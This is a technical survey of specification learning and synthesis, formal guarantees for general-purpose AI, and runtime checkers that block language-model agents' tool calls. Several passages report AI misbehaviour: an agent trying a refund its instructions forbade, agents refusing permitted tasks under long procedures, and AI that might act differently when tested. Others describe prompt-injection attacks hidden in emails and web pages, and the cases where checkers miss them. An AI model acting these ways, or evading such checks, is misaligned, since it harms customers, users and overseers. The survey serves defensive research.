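This arbiter never gives an unrequested grant, although no rule forbids one. However, it always serves client 1 first if both clients make requests while nobody is waiting. The designer had to put one client first in the second run, perhaps arbitrarily, and the method turned that choice into a permanent priority. A designer who wants the clients to take turns in such cases has to add a run that shows them doing so.

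### How many runs are enough

The paper proves that for any safety specification, and any controller that satisfies it and has no unnecessary states, there is a finite set of runs the designer can supply from which the method returns exactly that controller. Adding more of the controller's runs does not change the result. If the controller has n states and m transitions, at most m + n² runs are needed, each with at most n + n² steps.

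For the arbiter in the table, which has 3 states and 12 transitions, this bound is 21 runs of up to 12 steps, but two runs totaling five steps were enough. The arbiter's response rules are not safety properties, so the method replaces the specification with a stricter one that limits waiting to k steps, and increases k if this fails.

The proof constructs the runs from the finished controller, which a designer does not have. In practice, the designer runs the tool without examples, looks for bad behaviour in the result, writes down what should have happened, and runs the tool again. The researchers did this for a lift with two floors. The first controller moved the lift between floors when nobody had pressed a button. Given three example runs, the tool took 3.1 seconds to produce a controller that moves the lift only when necessary.

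They also specified an electric bike that can brake with its rim brake or with its motor, which recharges the battery. The rules forbade recharging in some situations but never required it, so both Strix and the new tool returned a controller that never recharges. The researchers added one run in which the bike recharges while braking and another in which it uses the rim brake because the battery is full. The resulting controller recharges whenever the cyclist brakes and the battery is not full.

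These controllers were small enough for the researchers to inspect by eye. In a controller with thousands of states, a designer could easily miss the behaviour that needs an example.

Examples add little to the time synthesis takes. Like ordinary synthesis, the method takes doubly exponential time in the length of the LTL formula, but it takes only polynomial time in the total length of the example runs. Checking whether a partial machine can be completed is the difficult step. If two histories lead to the same state, the controller must continue the same way after both, and finding a continuation that works for both can take exponential time even when ordinary synthesis for the same rules is easy. The tool saves time by computing a compact description of the winning positions once and reusing it for every check.

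### Constraining the shape of a formula

Without core rules, the whole specification has to come from the examples. Watanabe and colleagues synthesised controllers from automata learned from demonstrations. Other researchers learn formulas from good and bad runs. One difficulty is that the smallest formula that fits the runs is often useless as a specification.

ATLAS, the tool by Zhang and colleagues that found mutual exclusion with some help from the analyst, lets users constrain the formula's syntax tree and rank goals for the formula by priority. A solver then searches for a formula that fits the sample, satisfies the constraints and meets the goals as well as possible.

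In one example, two processes deadlock because each is waiting for the other. From this bad run and the template G(φ → F ψ), a learner may return "whenever process 0 is waiting, it eventually reaches its first instruction". This would rule out the deadlock, but only indirectly. If the user adds the constraint that ψ must come after φ in the program's code, ATLAS returns "whenever process 0 is waiting, it eventually enters the critical section".

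ATLAS can also repair an existing formula while keeping as many of its parts as possible. One specification required a robot arm to reach a green region and avoid a red one. Given runs labeled by whether the arm also visited a blue region, ATLAS kept the old formula and added F blue.

Zhang and colleagues compared three tools on 138 problems with constraints, allowing three minutes for each. ATLAS solved 113. Neider and Gavran's SAT-based learner, which had to list formulas until one met the constraints, solved 35. LTLSketcher, which fills in blanks in a partial formula, solved 13. The researchers counted a problem as solved only if the tool returned one of the formulas they had in mind, which is a stricter test than fitting the sample.

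But the constraints contained part of the answer, and LTLSketcher could not express all of them. The problems also came from use cases that Zhang and colleagues had designed to show what constraints can do, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured ATLAS.

### A rule that no controller can satisfy

A formula can fit every example and still be impossible to enforce. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* describes a buffer that receives data from 20 senders. Without constraints, ATLAS returned F x, where x is sender 16's request signal. As a specification, this formula requires the controller to ensure that sender 16 eventually makes a request. But the controller cannot set this signal, and the environment can keep it low forever.

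The paper's own tool, GR1MINE, searches only for GR(1) specifications and requires each signal to be labeled as an input or an output. Recurrence assumptions may contain only inputs, and recurrence guarantees only outputs. GR1MINE could therefore use the input x in the assumption G F x, but not in a recurrence guarantee.

Because GR(1) fixes the position of every temporal operator, GR1MINE only has to find the conditions that go between them. It first tries conditions made of a single signal or its negation, then combinations of two signals, then three. At each size, it varies the number of assumptions and guarantees and whether to include initial and safety conditions. A good trace must satisfy all the guarantees if it satisfies all the assumptions, while a bad trace must satisfy all the assumptions and violate at least one guarantee.

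GR1MINE searches with a SAT solver, as Neider and Gavran's method does. It gives the solver the constraints that describe the individual conditions only once, because they stay the same when the number of assumptions or guarantees changes. When that number changes, GR1MINE replaces only the constraints that connect the conditions to the good and bad labels. The solver can then reuse what it learned from one failed combination when it tries the next.

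The researchers compared GR1MINE with two versions of ATLAS, one that could return any LTL formula and one restricted to a GR(1) form. Half of the 120 test problems came from GR(1) specifications of hardware and half from other specifications in the synthesis competition. The table shows how many problems each tool solved within three minutes:

| Problems | GR1MINE | ATLAS, any LTL formula | ATLAS, GR(1) form |
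|---|---|---|---|
| From GR(1) specifications | 60 of 60 | 33 (3 unrealizable) | 22 |
| From other specifications | 38 of 60 | 18 (9 unrealizable) | 1 |

All 98 formulas from GR1MINE were realizable. The 12 unrealizable formulas from ATLAS all required the controller to make an input true, and the researchers describe the other 39 ATLAS formulas as trivial. The comparison with the restricted version of ATLAS is less informative, because the researchers limited it to one assumption and one guarantee, both recurrence conditions.

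### Is realizability guaranteed?

The paper's conclusion says that GR1MINE guarantees realizable formulas, but the paper contains no proof of this. The 98 realizable formulas are an observation.

The result is unsurprising for formulas without safety conditions, because their guarantees involve only outputs. A controller can therefore ignore its inputs and satisfy the guarantees one after another, provided each can be satisfied. For example, the alternating arbiter satisfies G F g1 and G F g2 this way.

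A safety guarantee may also mention current inputs. If client 1 happened to make a request at every step of every good run, GR1MINE could return G r1 as a guarantee, which no controller can enforce. Separating inputs from outputs makes such formulas less likely but does not rule them out. A synthesis tool could test each formula and reject the unrealizable ones.

### Realizable but not intended

A realizable formula that fits all the examples may still differ from the specification that produced them. The researchers generated the traces from known specifications, so they could have checked how often GR1MINE recovered the original. They report only whether the formulas fit the traces and were realizable, and how long the search took. They call some of ATLAS's formulas trivial because a one-state controller satisfies them, but they do not give controller sizes for GR1MINE's formulas.

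Each sample contained only 20 good and 20 bad traces. Each trace had six stored steps, with the final steps repeating forever. Under mutual exclusion, such a trace can contain grants to at most six clients, so with 20 clients, no good trace of this length can show all of them repeatedly requesting the bus and getting it. The researchers tried lengths from four to eight, but longer traces did not produce formulas that captured more of the original specification.

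The separation of inputs from outputs also excludes some intended rules. In Pnueli's handshake, the arbiter guarantees G F(r1 ↔ g1), which mentions an input and an output, so GR1MINE cannot return it. It could return

(G F r1 ∧ G F r2) → (G F g1 ∧ G F g2).

The alternating arbiter satisfies this formula too. So does an arbiter that stops serving client 1 once client 2 has no more requests, because the assumption is then false.

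### Choosing between realizable repairs

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) presents a method that checks realizability during the search. Like the repair method for the mine pump's shield, it weakens a specification after a run violates one of the specification's assumptions, and changes the guarantees only if necessary. It can add a condition that must hold for a rule to apply, add another way to satisfy the rule, or require something eventually instead of immediately.

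One of their examples is an arbiter with an extra input a, which is true while the bus is active. The arbiter must not give grants while the bus is inactive. The original specification assumes that the bus is always active (G a), but in one run it is inactive at step 0. An earlier method by Buckworth and colleagues dropped both this assumption and the rule against grants on an inactive bus. The resulting specification is realizable, but it allows grants that the designer had forbidden.

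Georgescu and colleagues point out two weaker assumptions that make it possible to keep every guarantee. One is G F a, "the bus is active infinitely often". The other is G((g1 ∨ g2) → a), "the bus is active whenever a client has a grant".

The second assumption has a serious flaw if we read the specification as a plain "assumptions imply guarantees". Suppose client 1 makes a request and the bus stays inactive forever. The arbiter can win by giving client 1 a grant anyway, since this makes the assumption false and frees the arbiter from all its guarantees. The robot that parked in the obstacle's corner exploited the same kind of loophole. The arbiter cannot make G F a false, because it has no influence on a.

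In all five case studies, Georgescu and colleagues found repairs that kept every original guarantee. The arbiter shows that keeping guarantees in the specification does not ensure that the controller will satisfy them.

### Rules about numbers

The tools above need a list of true-or-false propositions, but many logs contain numbers, such as a player's coordinates in a game. In *Mining Beyond the Bools*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) learn formulas in TSLf, a version of temporal stream logic for finite traces. TSLf formulas can contain comparisons, such as x = goalx, and updates, such as [x ← x + 1], which means x increases by 1 at the next step.

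The method first finds functions that describe how the numbers change. If x goes from 1 to 2, the function could be x + 1 or the constant 2. The method looks for functions that fit many steps at once, so a later step from 2 to 3 rules out the constant. If several functions fit the same step, it picks the one that fits most often across all the logs. This turns each trace into a sequence of true-or-false facts, so an extended version of Bolt can search for a formula.

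The smallest formula that separates wins from losses is often just "the player eventually reaches the goal", which doesn't require the player to avoid danger on the way. Kouteili and colleagues therefore look for two formulas, the smallest of the form F ψ and the smallest of the form G φ, and give both to a synthesis tool.

They illustrate this with FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a grid without stepping into holes. From two wins and two losses, the method learned to reach the goal and never to move up. The second rule fit the four traces only by coincidence, and a controller that followed it walked straight down into a hole. With this loss added to the examples, the method learned to avoid two of the three holes, and the next controller fell into the third. After that loss, the method learned to avoid all three. Each failure provided the missing bad example. Learning from failures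 this way is acceptable in a game but would not be with a real robot.

The experiments used fixed sets of traces, half of them good and half bad. Kouteili and colleagues compared their method with three imitation methods, which learn which action to take in each situation from up to 1,000 good traces. The table shows wins on 50 boards that differed from one another:

| Game | Training boards | TSLf, 8 traces | TSLf, 24 traces | Best imitation result |
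|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | always the same | 24 | 50 | 24 |
| FrozenLake | varied | 45 | 50 | 42 |
| CliffWalking | always the same | 17 | 17 | 22 |
| CliffWalking | varied | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In FrozenLake, the rule compares the player's position with the positions of the holes, so it still works when the holes move. The imitation methods mostly learned routes around particular holes. They had no bad traces to learn from, but they did receive a list of the available actions, which TSLf mining did not.

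In CliffWalking, the player has to walk around a cliff. The cliff on the fixed training board was one row high, and the learned rule mentioned only the bottom row. The rule failed on boards with higher cliffs. Increasing the traces from 8 to 40 did not help, because they all came from the same board. With varied boards, 8 traces were enough, but one of the imitation methods needed only 4.

The method also depends on what people put into the logs and the synthesis problem. The FrozenLake logs list the coordinates of every hole, and the CliffWalking logs include the height of the cliff. For blackjack, Kouteili and colleagues had to supply thresholds such as 17, because the method cannot discover which numbers matter. They also wrote templates by hand to specify where the player starts and where the board ends for the synthesis tool.

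Learning the formulas took at most 14 seconds, but synthesising a controller took an average of 3 minutes for blackjack and 21 to 38 minutes for the grid games. No algorithm can decide for every TSLf formula whether it is realizable, so the synthesis tool may never return an answer for some learned rules.

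## Formal rules for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2026

A general-purpose AI system can give advice, write software and operate other programs, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose formal guarantees even for such systems. Their proposal has three parts:

- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable.
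- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A verifier proves that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification sets a limit on the risk that a sequence has harmful uses, and the world model relates molecular structures to disease. The machine makes a sequence only if the verifier confirms that its risk is below the limit.

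The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that an AI obeys the specification for n steps, and the probability that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The AI then obeys the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest that operators could approve a system for a limited time and verify it again before extending its use.

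### Why testing is not enough

Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users still found ways around its safety measures within a day. Test results also apply only to conditions like those tested. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without help, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only as long as other drivers behave as they did during the test. A capable AI might also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

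Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers had a better theory, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

The proposal does not require anyone to understand how the AI works, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof even if the proof is very hard to find. The language models that write circuits for a model checker to verify already work this way on a small scale. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

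### Learned specifications and synthesis

Dalrymple and colleagues expect people to write some specifications by hand and to learn others from data. They cite Neider and Gavran's formula learner and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' work on demonstrations. They also suggest that an AI could look for cases where two candidate specifications differ. A person who saw one trace with a late, unanswered request could then choose between r → F g and G(r → F g).

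Reactive synthesis could construct backup controllers. In one example, a monitor in a self-driving car checks whether road conditions still match the world model. If they don't, the car switches to a backup controller that follows fewer rules and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes how an agent could obtain specifications, a world model and a strategy while it runs. In an unfamiliar situation, a language model proposes temporal-logic formulas based on instructions or the agent's first exploratory runs, and writes a small program to serve as the world model. A verifier checks the program against the formulas and returns counterexamples, which the language model uses to revise its proposals. Synthesis or reinforcement learning then produces a strategy, and the agent's next runs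 provide new data.

This is a research agenda, and Delgrange gives an example of how it could go wrong. A warehouse robot finds a shortcut that its learned model predicts is safe, because the model had no data on the forklifts that use that route. The verifier must therefore also track where the model has too little data to be trusted. A wrong formula would be harder to detect, since the verifier can only check the program against the formulas it is given.

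### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of that risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

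Dickson considers the DNA machine far beyond current science. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, the verifier would have to simulate human bodies for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

A commenter on the essay called this a straw man, because the proposal includes machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a much narrower requirement. But Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of limiting the risk from any sequence, and Dickson's objection is strong against that example.

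Dickson also wrote that supporters hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that this misrepresents the proposal, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the related objection that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

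Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They add that an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough to model. This is a reason to think an accurate model could exist, but not that people could read and check it.

Harm is also hard to define. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on who reads it and what they do next. Dickson points out that even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is a vague concept, and warn that a simpler substitute may stop matching what people mean by harm once a capable AI optimises for it.

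One of their answers is to write the specification for the whole system, because engineers can formally define a collision, while nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Another is to make the rule stricter than necessary. For human behaviour, the world model could allow a range of responses, and the verifier would check the specification against all of them.

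A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, asked how anyone could do this for human psychology. This is hard because, as the vehicle's shield shows, fewer actions remain safe when the model allows the environment to do more. For example, if the model allows readers to misuse any message, a chatbot is safe only if it never answers.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that neural networks are too large to verify, since even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The proposal partly avoids this problem, because the verifier can check each output instead of the network. Its supporters also expect AI to do most of the work of finding proofs.

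Dickson agrees that AI will probably help with proofs, but doubts that it will soon help much with models and specifications. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that AI coding agents could make verified software practical at scale, and ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its agenda.

Some limits on verification would remain even with unlimited computing power. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any sound verification system whose proofs a program can list will be unable to prove some safe cases safe, because they contain more information than a fixed formal system can capture. Such a verifier is still safe to use if it rejects whatever it cannot prove, but it will also reject some safe systems.

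Finally, Dickson asks how anyone would know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether it is the system described in the proof. Supporters of the proposal also treat this as an open problem.

### A narrower programme

The main attempt to build these tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme originally directed by Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) proposed that people and frontier AI together build a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that would fully understand the real-world effects of another AI's actions. The programme aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through such gatekeepers.

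In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained AI models to use its tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably learn many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to the tools themselves.

By May 2026, Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director. The revised programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on letting many AI agents write software with proofs of correctness, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the programme also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications, but existing projects will continue to their scheduled end.

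The new goal avoids some of the strongest objections, because a specification for a firewall does not need a definition of harm or a model of human behaviour. But a verified firewall limits what attackers can do to one system, whereas the original aim was to limit what an AI could cause.

The new thesis also focuses more on whether the specifications are right. Ammann writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need tools that show edge cases and counterexamples.

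### Authenticate before reading an order

Other researchers have built checkers for a much smaller problem. A language-model agent acts through tools, which are functions such as "read an order" or "issue a refund". The model writes a tool's name and arguments, and ordinary software runs the tool. A checker can inspect this tool call and block it before the tool runs.

Suppose a shop requires its agent to authenticate a customer before reading an order. In LTL, the rule is ¬read W auth, which means that the agent does not read an order until authentication has succeeded. This is the automaton for the rule:

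| State | Authentication succeeds | Agent reads an order | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not authenticated (start) | Authenticated | Violation | Not authenticated |
| Authenticated | Authenticated | Authenticated | Authenticated |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The checker tracks the current state. When the agent proposes a call, the checker looks up the next state. If that state is "violation", the checker blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. The agent can then authenticate the customer and try again.

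Under this rule, a customer could still log in and then ask for someone else's order. To prevent this, the checker has to compare the customer's identity with the owner of the order. It can pass the result to the automaton as another true-or-false fact, or it can use an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to statements about numbers and text.

### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which uses a solver. Its version of the rule requires that an earlier search for the customer's account succeeded and that the order exists and belongs to that customer. Agent-C can look up the order's owner in the shop's database.

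Before each call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the record of earlier ones, and the solver checks whether the extended record complies with the rules. If it does not, the model has to generate another call. With open-weight models, Agent-C can check a call while the model is still writing it and replace a single argument. Companies that run closed models do not reveal all the probabilities this requires, so with those models Agent-C replaces the whole call.

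Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline:

| Model | Rule conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Task success without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Agent-C should achieve the 100% by design, because it blocks every call that breaks the formal rules. The gain in task success is more informative, because it shows that the agents could usually find a permitted way to continue. But a task counts as a success only if the agent also followed the policy, so part of the gain may come from tasks that the agents previously completed by breaking a rule.

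Kamath and colleagues, who developed Agent-C, also compared it with two other safeguards on open-weight models. AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, lets developers write rules with a triggering event, conditions and a response. DynaGuard is a language model that judges the agent's outputs against a policy. Average conformance was 38% without a safeguard, 74% with DynaGuard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Qwen3-32B's success rate on the shop's tasks was 26% without a safeguard, 10% with DynaGuard, 37% with AgentSpec and 53% with Agent-C.

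A formal rule can also be looser than the policy behind it. The shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, which its instructions forbade, and Agent-C blocked the attempt.

Kamath and colleagues call their formula for this policy a faithful translation. The formula accepts a refund if the payment method matches the original one or has "gift_card" in its name. It does not check whether the gift card already exists or belongs to the customer, so enforcing those conditions depends on the refund tool.

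### ContrAgent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses automata to check an agent's calls. Its tool, ContrAgent, uses rules in LTLf, each with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet. The tool computes facts such as "the refund is at most $42" from each call and passes them to the automata. In one test, the checks added 0.16 milliseconds per call.

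ContrAgent cannot enforce a response rule, such as "send a confirmation after each refund", by blocking calls. Instead, at the end of the session, it reminds the agent of all the actions the rules still require, and records a violation if the agent does not take them.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of tasks in which agents must follow operating procedures in seven areas, such as banking and healthcare. Some tasks are permitted by the procedures and others are forbidden. The table shows the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed and the share of forbidden tasks that it correctly did not carry out:

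| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With the procedure in the prompt, the agent often refused permitted tasks, and this became worse as procedures grew longer. It completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two constraints, but only 18% of those with ten or more. With ContrAgent, the agent completed at least 77% at every length.

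The agent in these tests was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025. A stronger model would probably follow written procedures better, which would reduce ContrAgent's advantage. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the prompt stopped only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 still broke rules often enough in the Agent-C tests for a checker to be useful.

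The same rules did less well in a larger test on recorded runs. Xiao and colleagues applied them to 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models, and the rules caught about 75%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rules caught 55% of 95 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to violations their rules do not cover. The 98% may therefore overstate how well the rules would work on other tasks. False alarms were rare, at less than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

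Xiao and Liu are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, a company whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so an independent test would be valuable.

### Rules that block every next step

Before the agent runs, ContrAgent checks whether all the rules can hold together, but satisfiable rules may still be unrealizable. While the agent runs, ContrAgent checks each rule separately.

Suppose one rule requires a refund as the next action whenever an order turns out to be urgent, and another forbids refunds before a manager approves them. The agent can follow both rules by getting approval before it looks up the order. If it looks up the order without approval and the order is urgent, it has to break one of them. A refund breaks the second rule, and any other action, or ending the session, breaks the first.

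Neither rule on its own makes the checker block the lookup. A shield computed from a safety game would block it until the manager had approved a refund. The simpler check is enough for the many policies that only forbid actions until some condition is met, because the agent can always comply by stopping.

### Where the rules come from

Developers of these checkers mostly write the rules by hand or have a language model translate them from policy documents. Xiao and colleagues had a language model translate the rules and people review the results. They leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work. For SOPBench, they could start from procedures already written as structured lists of conditions, which are easier to translate than an ordinary staff manual.

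ContrAgent can also learn rules from recorded runs. Xiao and colleagues tried this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails, web pages and other material that an agent reads. For comparison, they built a rule from the benchmark's descriptions of its tasks and environments, without using the attacks. This rule flags any address or account that first appeared in such material rather than in the user's request, and ContrAgent blocks actions directed at flagged addresses or accounts unless they are legitimate targets of the task. Across 22 models, this rule reduced the success rate of attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%.

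The learned rules reduced it further, to 1.7%. However, Xiao and colleagues tested the rules on the same attacks they learned them from, and the rules include details that a new attacker would change, such as the attackers' addresses and the text of the hidden instructions. As with a formula that only restates its sample, the good score is no evidence that the rules would work on new cases. Xiao and colleagues describe the test only as a diagnostic.

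The 5.3% figure is a better guide to new attacks, but it is also somewhat optimistic because the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's own solutions, which a real deployment would not have.

A fairer test would score rules learned from some attacks on other attacks with different addresses, wording and goals, and count how many legitimate actions the rules block. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learned Markov chains from runs of a security-testing agent, and the chains gave another model useful hints. But they describe an agent's usual behavior rather than which actions it is allowed to take.

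In another test, Xiao and colleagues examined recorded customer service runs in which Claude 3.7 had achieved the right result. In 97% to 99% of them, the agent had written to the user and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. A miner that learned from these runs would miss that rule, and might even infer a rule requiring the agent to do both at once.

### What tool calls leave out

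A rule over tool calls can restrict which tools an agent uses, in what order, how often and with which arguments. It can also refer to tool results and any data the checker can look up. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves that software around an AI enforces such rules. It notes that the rules cannot cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation, because these depend on what the AI's output means.

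A rule can ensure that an agent emails only the customer, but not that the email is honest. It can forbid certain words, but an agent can mislead someone without using them. A developer could have another language model judge whether the email is honest and pass its verdict to the automaton as a fact, but the rule would then be only as reliable as that model.

On AgentDojo, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. Some of these distracted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through the text of its reply. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values.

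Even for rules about tool calls, the proof covers only a model of the software. *Containment Verification* notes that its theorem applies to an abstract state machine, not to the Python program that runs. It also describes a case in which the proof succeeds and all the automatic reviews pass, yet nothing monitors the agent's actions, because part of the safety condition never applies to anything. It proposes checking, before the final proof, that each part of the condition applies to at least one situation that can occur.
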